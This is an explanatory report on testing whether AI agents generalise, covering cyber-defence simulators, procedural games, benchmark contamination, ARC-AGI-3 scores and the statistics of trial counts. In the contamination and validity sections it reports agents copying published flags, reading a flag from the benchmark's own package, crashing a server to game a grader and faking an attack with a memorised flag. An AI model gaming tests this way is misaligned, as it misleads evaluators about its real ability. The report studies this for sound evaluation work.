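# Measuring whether AI agents generalise: real systems compared with games and simulations

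## What generalisation means and what a test of it needs

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal. It generalises when it also succeeds in situations that differ from those in its training. Suppose an agent learns to defend a network of 20 computers well, and the company then adds five more. If the defence still works on all 25, the agent probably learned something about defending networks. If it fails, the agent learned only the original network, and its success there was not evidence that it could defend others.

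Many trained defenders can't run on the larger network at all, which is worse than a collapse. Dudman and Bull (2025) explain why in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*. In the usual design, the agent's input is a list of numbers with a fixed set of slots for each machine, and its list of possible actions is laid out the same way. An agent trained on twenty machines has no slots for a twenty-first, so someone has to resize its neural network and train it again. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, avoided this problem with a design that can take in any number of machines. This let them test their defenders on network sizes absent from training, and their results show how easily such a test misleads.

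### Contexts and the generalisation gap

The environment is everything the agent acts on and observes, which here means the network, its users and its attacker. The policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the agent receives a number called a reward after each step. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

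Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard formal framework, a family of decision problems in which each problem is labelled by its context, $c$. A context is one version of the task, such as one game level or one network layout. It determines how an episode starts, what the agent can observe, how the environment responds to actions and what earns reward, and it can change only between episodes. Kirk and colleagues also assume that the set of available actions is the same in every context. This assumption is hard to meet in network defence, where each new machine adds new actions.

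The attacker is also part of the context. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared defenders that had each trained against a single scripted attacker. One of these attackers used inside knowledge of the network to take an efficient route through it. The defender trained against this specialised attacker did worse on average than the one trained against a less specialised attacker. The paper suggests that neither defender fully generalises.

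Write $R(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. The generalisation gap is the average over training contexts minus the average over contexts held back for the test:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in \text{train}}[R(\pi, c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \in \text{test}}[R(\pi, c)]$$

Say agent A scores 96, 94, 97 and 93 on its four training networks, an average of 95, and then 90, 60 and 75 on three new ones, an average of 75. Its gap is 20. Agent B averages 80 in training and 74 on the new networks, a gap of 6. A still scores one point higher on the new networks, but Kirk and colleagues point out that someone deploying an agent somewhere new might reasonably pick B, because B's training score better predicts how it will perform there. But an agent that acts at random might score 30 on every network and get a perfect gap of 0. They therefore recommend judging agents mainly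 on test performance and using the gap as a supplement.

The gap also fails as a measure of generalisation when scores in different contexts aren't comparable. Symes Thompson and colleagues used Yawning Titan, a very abstract network simulator, and rewarded the defender at each of 100 steps with the share of machines still uncompromised, so a perfect episode scores 100. They trained three defenders, one each on random networks of 10, 20 and 40 machines, and ran every defender on 1,000 random networks of each size. Average returns were as follows.

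| Training size | Tested on 10 machines | Tested on 20 machines | Tested on 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 machines | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 machines | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

The defender trained on 10-machine networks has a gap of minus 3.8 when it moves to 40 machines, but this doesn't mean it defends unfamiliar networks better than familiar ones. The simulated attacker hits one machine per step regardless of network size, so a larger network loses a smaller share of its machines and every score rises. A more informative comparison is down a column, against the defender trained on that size. By that measure, the 10-machine defender does as well on 40 machines as the 40-machine specialist. The 20-machine defender does worse than the specialist even though its gap is only 0.7. It leaves 4.5% of the network compromised on average, compared with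 the specialist's 2.4%.

Two agents with similar average scores can also have very different worst episodes. On 10-machine networks, the 40-machine defender averages only a point less than the specialist, but its worst episode scored 16.1, close to losing the whole network, while the specialist's worst scored 91.0. That difference matters to anyone who has to defend one actual network.

Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, addressed the comparability problem by adding lower and upper reference points for the scores. They trained agents on a simulated network of 13 machines and tested them, with no further training, on variants with 10 to 16 machines. The best possible score was zero. Their best general agent averaged −113 (±63), agents trained separately for each variant averaged −78 (±42), and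 untrained agents averaged −2,104. The spread around the first two averages is wide, so it is uncertain how much performance the general agent lost by not specialising. There is much less doubt that it learned something transferable.

### How far the test strays from the training

Kirk and colleagues sort tests by how the test contexts relate to the training contexts. In the traditional arrangement, the agent is tested on the same problem it trained on. The gap between training and test scores is then zero by construction, and an agent can score as well by memorising as by understanding. Kirk and colleagues note that agents that score well this way often fail when the environment changes slightly, sometimes when only the random seed that sets the starting position is different.

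A stricter test draws new contexts from the same distribution as the training contexts. This is simple with procedurally generated games, in which a program builds each level from a random seed, and with random networks. Symes Thompson and colleagues ran a test of this type when they ran their 20-machine defender on new 20-machine networks. Such a test shows whether an agent has memorised particular layouts, but not how it would handle changes that the generator never produces.

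That requires test contexts from outside the training distribution, as the 40-machine networks were for the 20-machine defender. Test contexts can differ from training to different degrees. Kirk and colleagues imagine a robot whose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. A test with friction at 0.2 uses a value the robot did not encounter in training, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to cope with it unless the designers build in prior knowledge or let the agent adapt as it runs. The move from a simulator to reality can be described in the same way, with simulated and real conditions as two groups of contexts in one family. A claim that an agent generalises therefore needs to specify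 the contexts it generalises across.

### Language-model agents and contamination

All of this assumes that the tester knows the training contexts. That is usually true for a reinforcement-learning agent, because the researchers built the simulator and chose every network in it. A language-model agent, by contrast, is a general-purpose language model given tools and run in a loop so that it can act. The prompts, tools and control code around the model are its scaffold, and the policy is the model and scaffold together. The model's training text is a large part of the internet plus material the developer doesn't disclose, so the tester lacks one side of the subtraction and can only guess whether a test context is unseen.

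The name for the resulting problem is contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, define it as information about the answer reaching the system by some route other than the ability under test. They distinguish five routes:

- Direct: the test item itself was in the training data.
- Derivative: the item stayed private, but the published material behind it was in the training data. They single out cybersecurity as a field where this is endemic, because vulnerabilities go into public reports before anyone turns them into test questions.
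- Temporal: the item asks for a prediction, and the model's training data already includes the outcome.
- Distributional: the item is new, but it follows a template so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the agent finds the answer during the test, on the web or in files left lying in the test environment.

Keeping a test set private blocks only direct contamination. Acquired contamination depends on what a particular agent did in a particular run, so nobody can certify a benchmark as permanently clean. Disclosure is also poor. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 41 documents from AI developers and evaluation papers, and none of the documents addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed, so the audit's finer percentages deserve little weight.

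The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Until recently, developers reported scores on it for almost every new model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model spent up to 15 turns trying to get three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal details of the tasks. Each could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. Google's model could do so from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI concluded that gains in scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them.

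Security tests have the same weakness. Many use capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must recover a hidden string, the flag, so scoring is automatic. After a competition, the players publish their solutions. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested three models, all now well behind the frontier, on an old public collection and then on five live competitions with previously unreleased tasks. The success rate was 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the live ones. Differences in difficulty may explain some of that gap. The competitions' public difficulty ratings looked broadly similar, but Lee and colleagues call them a coarse guide and say they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of published solutions.

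Their evidence for acquired contamination is more direct. When they gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old collection rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or look up a published solution. In one run the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. They also told an agent to ignore anything it remembered about the task, and its success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. That result is hard to interpret because the instruction may also have suppressed legitimate knowledge. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a safeguard, since their effect depends on the system under test obeying them.

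A memorised answer can look like skill. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes models that write out a whole attack in a single response, inventing the target machine's replies and ending with a flag recalled from training, without ever interacting with the target. Statistical detectors of memorisation don't help much with such cases. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that they assess a benchmark as a whole, so someone has to read the record of what the agent did to judge an individual solution.

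Contamination may not always matter much. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark built from real codebases and vulnerability reports, tested for an effect on its own scores and reported a limited one. The effect has to be measured case by case. Until that is done, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends some sensible defaults, which are to write tasks after the model's training cutoff, alter them so that memorised solutions fail, and treat a score on a public benchmark as an upper bound.

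### From games to live systems

Contexts also differ in how much of the real world they contain. For agents that attack or defend networks, the settings form a rough ladder:

1. A game, whose rules are the whole of its world.
2. A simulator, a program that computes the effects of actions from a simplified model. In Yawning Titan a computer amounts to little more than a vulnerability score and a flag for whether the attacker holds it. Dudman and Bull contrast it with PrimAITE, a more detailed simulator that adds ordinary users and more realistic attack techniques.
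3. An emulation, in which real software runs on virtual machines that stand in for a real system.
4. A cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises.
5. An isolated copy of a real product, the same software that customers use, cut off from the customers.
6. A live system, with real users and real consequences.

Each step closer to a real system generally makes a trial slower, more expensive and harder to repeat, but removes some reason to doubt the result. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and its performance on the system being simulated. Measuring it requires results from both, but often only one of them exists. Nyberg and Johnson note that CybORG, the simulator behind a well-known series of public defence competitions, was meant to come with a matching emulator. The public release contains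 only the simulator, and its developers have confirmed that work on the emulator has stopped.

### External validity and the mix of tasks

External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. But the test must first measure what its builders intended. NIST, the US standards institute, says that tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and withstand attempts to game them. In logs from some of its own security tests, NIST found models crashing a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. It calls this grader gaming and distinguishes it from contamination, because the model exploits the scoring without having learned anything about the answer. Scoring can also fail correct work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them,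 including tests that rejected correct fixes. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks there are broken too.

Even a sound test yields an average that depends on which tasks it includes. Annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who knew the code. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that they put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks at more than four hours. As an illustration, two agents with invented success rates can be compared on that mix and on a job in which 10% of tasks take under 15 minutes, 30% take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 60% take longer.

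| | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 h | Over 1 h | Average, SWE-bench Verified mix | Average, mostly long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 80% | 30% | 81% | 52% |
| Agent B | 85% | 75% | 50% | 77% | 61% |

Neither agent changed between the last two columns, yet A's score fell by 30 points and the order reversed. The order doesn't always reverse in real comparisons. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, success rates on live competitions were less than half those on the old collection, but the three models finished in the same order. A benchmark can therefore rank models fairly well even if it poorly predicts how often they will succeed. Publishing the success rate for each band of difficulty next to the average at least lets readers recalculate the average for their own mix of work.

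## How games make generalisation cheap to measure

The builder of a game can choose its mix of tasks. In procedural generation, a program called a generator produces any number of levels, and researchers can decide beforehand which ones the agent will train on. The generator always builds the same level from the same seed.

### From a seed to a score

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple game for this purpose called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A test goes like this:

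1. The generator uses the seed to choose a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear.
2. The researchers pick a set of seeds for training, say 500. Each training episode uses a level drawn at random from those 500.
3. When training ends they freeze the agent, so that it can't learn anything during the test.
4. They run it for 10,000 episodes on training levels and 10,000 on levels from other seeds, and compare the two averages. The difference is the generalisation gap.

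CoinRun has about 4.3 billion seeds, so a test level is very unlikely to be one the agent has already played. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so its score is effectively the percentage of levels it completes.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also with no limit, in which case an agent met about two million different levels. Every agent got 256 million steps of training. They repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets, and ran it with a small neural network and a deeper one. Some of their results:

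| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both kinds of agent finished nearly all of those levels and failed on a third of new ones.

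The small network's gap shrank from 32.7 points with 100 levels to 1.7 with 16,000, but about a third of that reduction came from a lower training score. The deeper network's gap fell below two points with 4,000 levels, and its training score dropped very little. The number of levels an agent needs depends partly on the agent and partly on the game. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents to find their way through random mazes, 16,000 mazes still left a gap of almost 12 points, and the gap closed only at around 128,000.

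Researchers can use a test like this to compare training methods. On a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, the group tried four standard ways of discouraging a neural network from memorising. All four helped, but making the agent's behaviour more random during training helped more than any of them.

### Sixteen games instead of one

One game provides little evidence about agents in general, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels that includes CoinRun. They described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained agents for 200 million steps per game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on the small sets did much worse on new levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, the training score also rose once the set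 passed a certain size. The researchers attribute this to the natural progression of easy and hard levels in a large set, which helps an agent that can apply what it learns on one level to the next.

The researchers also gave agents the same levels in the same order every time, roughly as older Atari benchmarks do. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but putting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

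The 16 games use different points systems, so Cobbe and colleagues rescaled each score before averaging:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average return, $R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent that can't see the screen, and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable return. Correcting for $R_{\min}$ matters because an agent that can't see the screen can already score half the maximum in CoinRun, which would otherwise look like skill.

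Measuring generalisation takes substantial computing time even in games. Training on one Procgen game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so training on all 16 takes about 384. Cobbe and colleagues considered it impractical to repeat the full range of training-set sizes regularly, and recommended 500 levels per game as a standard. The benchmark was still practical enough for a public competition in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where the organisers used it to rank entries. In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), they describe the competition as the first, to their knowledge, to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks.

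### What games have and real systems lack

Five properties of games make these experiments possible. Testers of real systems have to find a substitute for each.

| Property | In a game | On a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reset | The same seed brings back the same level. | Testers restore machines from saved copies where they can. On a live system the users and data have moved on. |
| Speed | A Procgen game runs thousands of steps per second on one processor core. | Software runs at its own pace, so testers run several copies in parallel or settle for fewer trials. |
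| Unambiguous score | The rules determine whether the agent reached the coin. | Testers plant a goal that a program can check, or experts read the record and judge it. |
| Harmless failure | The character dies and the next episode starts. | Testers isolate the system, limit what the agent may do and keep someone ready to stop it. |
| Known range of variation | The generator's code determines everything that can change. | Testers choose a sample of systems or past incidents without knowing the full range of what could occur. |

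The substitutes can also interfere with each other. Isolating a network makes failure harmless, but it removes the ordinary users whose activity a defender has to tell apart from an attack. Scoring is easy when evaluators plant a goal, but then there is always something to find.

### What the generator leaves out

The known range of variation is also the method's main limitation, because a held-out level is new only in the ways the generator allows. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to get the coin and an agent that has learned to run right and avoid obstacles would get the same score on every held-out level. To tell them apart, someone would have to think of moving the coin and change the generator to do it.

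Agents learn the quirks of the generator that makes their training levels. Cobbe and colleagues cite an experiment by Justesen and colleagues in which agents trained on generated levels and then played levels designed by people. The agents' performance on the human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator they had trained with. A defender trained on randomly generated networks faces the same problem when it moves to a network that people built over many years.

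Matching training conditions to the real ones as closely as possible isn't always best. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, using 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, which they rebuilt as simple grid games. They added random noise to the rules of some variants, so that the game would occasionally jump to a position that no legal move could produce. They trained one group of agents with the noise and another without it, then tested both with it. In several variants, the agents trained without noise did better. The same thing happened with a more meaningful change to Pac-Man. Agents trained against ghosts that moved at random did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts from the start. The effect is named by analogy with tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes faster indoors, out of the wind.

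The agents that trained with noise must have failed to find the best policy for the noisy game in their 1,000 episodes, since that policy would do at least as well there as any other. The result therefore reflects how easy a game is to learn from and doesn't mean that unrealistic training is better in principle. An agent can't learn to respond to situations it never meets, and Bono and colleagues also found that training without noise tended to lose when it led the agent to try different combinations of situation and move than training with noise did.

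The evidence is narrow, since most of the experiments used simple learners that store a value for every combination of situation and action in a table, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to agents based on large neural networks or to real environments. But the results are a reason to choose the training and test environments separately. A simplified simulator may be a good place to train an agent, but the agent still has to be tested under the conditions that matter.

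### Games for language-model agents

Holding back seeds gives much less protection when the agent is a language model, because of contamination. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this affected its first two ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, which consisted of puzzles on coloured grids. The test puzzles were private but closely resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. As evidence, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

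The third version, released in March 2026, therefore does not use a level generator. An in-house studio designed 135 small games by hand, each with several levels. The foundation published 25 and kept 110 private, and it deliberately made the private games harder and gave them different mechanics. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

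The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by experimenting and then win, on levels that get harder and build on earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge doesn't help much.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If the human reference player took $h$ actions on a level and the agent took $a$, the agent's score for that level is $(h/a)^2$, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean the agent won 60% of the games.

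To set a human baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games it kept, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a typical person can finish them all.

When the benchmark came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Some smaller models still scored far lower, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, at 2.8%.

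These scores depend heavily on the scaffold around the model, and ARC Prize reports results under two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is minimal and the same for every developer's model, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Standard scores for three newer models, which can be compared with the best scores on ARC Prize's list.

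| Model | Standard scaffold | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2 comes first in one column and third in the other. The columns are also easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard scaffold. GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol, but the gap is smaller than that comparison suggests.

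The fairness of a tailored scaffold depends on what its designers knew about the test. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had in effect overfitted the scaffold to particular games. The Provider Adapter is easier to defend because its features weren't made for these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all of a developer's customers, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

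GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run on a set of 55 private games cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The games themselves cost very little to run, as in Procgen, but a language model that generates long reasoning before each move is expensive to test.

Some games do not test generalisation. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only the images on the screen. That takes persistence over a very long game, but FireRed is decades old and the web is full of guides to it, so a model may have learned the route in training.

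### What a game score is evidence for

ARC Prize argues in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that its games isolate novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. An agent may fail at a real task because it lacks a fact about the software involved, but that can't explain a failure in one of these games. ARC Prize also records every run along with the model's reasoning, so researchers can look for the point where the agent misunderstood the rules.

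Counting actions provides information that a list of wins would miss. The top two entries in a 2025 preview contest worked mainly by trying as many moves as possible to find a winning combination. GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind search is very unlikely to be that efficient, so the result is strong evidence that the model can quickly work out the rules of a small unfamiliar world.

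It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games were. The private games are hidden, but a developer could still have trained its model on similar ones. The foundation believes models were trained this way on tasks resembling its earlier benchmarks. It tries to discount such preparation on its official leaderboard, but it can't see the training data.

These games are also very different from a computer network. ARC Prize says that they have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Nothing in the games changes while the agent is thinking, whereas an intruder on a network doesn't wait for the defender to act. The score counts all actions equally, but on a real system one command may read a file and another may delete a customer's database. The games deliberately avoid requiring specialist knowledge, while attacking or defending a network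 requires a lot of it.

A low score was no better a guide to practical ability. In March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1%, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper noted that AI coding tools had already found a substantial market. Models that could hardly get started in an unfamiliar game could still do useful work in a field they knew well. By November, the best models, each using its preferred scaffold, scored so close to 100% that the benchmark could no longer separate them. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

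## Why trials on real systems are expensive and how many are needed

Cobbe and colleagues ran 20,000 test episodes per agent in CoinRun, enough to measure a generalisation gap to within about a percentage point. Running as many trials on a real network, one after another at two and a half hours each, would take more than five years. The time and money each trial takes limit how many a team can run, while the number it needs depends on how small a difference or how rare a failure it wants to detect.

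### What one trial costs

A tester pays some costs once, however many runs follow, and others on every run. For $n$ runs the total is roughly

$$C = F + n\,(m + t + r + s + pD)$$

Here $F$ covers building and maintaining the test system and paying people to do the tasks for comparison. Each run adds the cost of the model ($m$), machine time ($t$), resetting the system ($r$), and people to supervise and grade ($s$). The last term is the expected cost of damage, which is the probability $p$ that the agent breaks something times the average cost $D$ of fixing it.

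For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in computing, or $1.84 each. The leaderboard has since grown, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counts 242 evaluations, each of one agent on one benchmark, costing about $46,000 in total. Testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800.

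These prices exclude most of the labour. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software for running the tests. That software was itself a large engineering project, and it needs upkeep. When OpenAI removed one setting from the interface to two of its models, several scaffolds stopped working.

Running a benchmark one task at a time could take weeks. One group cut this to hours by spreading the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, which its software set up and removed automatically. This gives results sooner but doesn't reduce the total machine time, and it works only for systems that a tester can copy, which excludes a company's live network. Even on an isolated copy of the network, testers have to reset every machine between trials by restoring its files, accounts and logs and checking that nothing remains from the last attack.

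Grading takes labour too, because an automatic score shows whether the agent reached the goal but not always how. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search the records of runs on four benchmarks. They found agents looking up the answers online and, in a simulated airline task, booking flights with the wrong credit card. On a real booking site, someone would have had to step in or pay for the mistake.

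The damage from one bad run can exceed the cost of the whole test. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless-car programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Later, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

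Human baselines take up people's time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and security, who worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. It recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable baselines. The rest failed, had problems such as forbidden use of AI tools, or involved tasks outside the study.

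Most of these baselines come from HCAST, METR's collection of 189 tasks. If nobody succeeded at a task, its listed time is only the task writer's forecast, as *Think Fast* (2026) explains. The public tasks take people between one minute and seven and a half hours. Three baselines for the longest task would take more than 20 hours of expert work, not counting failed attempts. Testing better agents requires longer tasks, so the expert time needed tends to rise as AI improves.

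Cheaper AI reduces some of these costs much more than others.

| Cost | Effect of cheaper AI |
|---|---|
| Building and maintaining the system | Falls in part. Coding agents can write test software, but hardware, licences and realistic data still cost money. |
| Wall-clock time | Falls a little. The model may respond faster, but scans, installations and reboots take as long as before. |
| Reset | Falls a little, mainly through better automation. |
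| Supervision and grading | Falls in part. A model can read the records, but people have to check its judgements and be ready to stop a dangerous run. |
| Human baselines | Doesn't fall, because the point is to measure people. |
| Model usage | Falls for a given level of ability, though the newest models often reason for longer. |
| Damage | Doesn't fall. It depends on what the agent can reach and how often it errs. |

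### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in twelve runs out of twelve. Its true success rate could still be well below 100%. If the rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve straight successes is $p^{12}$. An exact two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for error at each end, so its lower bound is the rate at which this streak would happen 2.5% of the time:

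$$p^{12} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/12} \approx 0.74$$

The perfect record is therefore compatible with an agent that fails about one time in four. With nine successes out of twelve, the interval runs from 43% to 95%, which barely narrows down the agent's success rate.

Comparing two agents takes many more runs, since both scores are uncertain. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of runs per agent is

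$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives about 350 runs per agent, or 700 in total. If each run takes an assumed 2.5 hours and the runs go one after another, the comparison takes over 70 days.

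| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per agent | Time for both agents, one run at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | about 30 | 6 days |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 | 17 days |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 | 73 days |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 | 306 days |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Running trials on twenty copies of the system at once would shorten the 73 days to less than four, but the total machine time would still be 1,750 hours.

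The price depends heavily on the agent and on how closely someone has to watch it. The 700 runs would cost about $1,300 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, or $238,000 at the $340 a game that GPT-6 Astra cost on ARC-AGI-3. If someone had to watch every run, at an assumed wage of $60 an hour, supervision would add $105,000 in either case.

Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose agent B succeeds where A fails on 15% of tasks, A succeeds where B fails on 5%, and they get the same result on the rest. The difference is still 10 points, but about 150 tasks are now enough, because tasks that are easy or hard for both agents no longer add noise to the comparison.

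A generalisation gap is also a difference between two averages, so measuring it takes many runs even for a single agent. If the agent succeeds on 70% of familiar networks and 60% of new ones, measuring the gap to within five points takes about 690 runs on each group. With 12 runs on each, a tester could easily miss the gap or find one in the wrong direction.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

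Some failures matter even if they happen once in a thousand runs, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. The question is then how high the failure rate could be when the tester has seen no failures. If the rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-f)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The full 5% goes on one side because only the upper bound matters. A hundred clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, a tester needs 3,000 clean runs, which would take about 312 days at 2.5 hours each. A single failure increases the number of runs needed.

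Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for RAND, a US research organisation. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do so.

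That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20% and to show that driverless cars are 20% better than people.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
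| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

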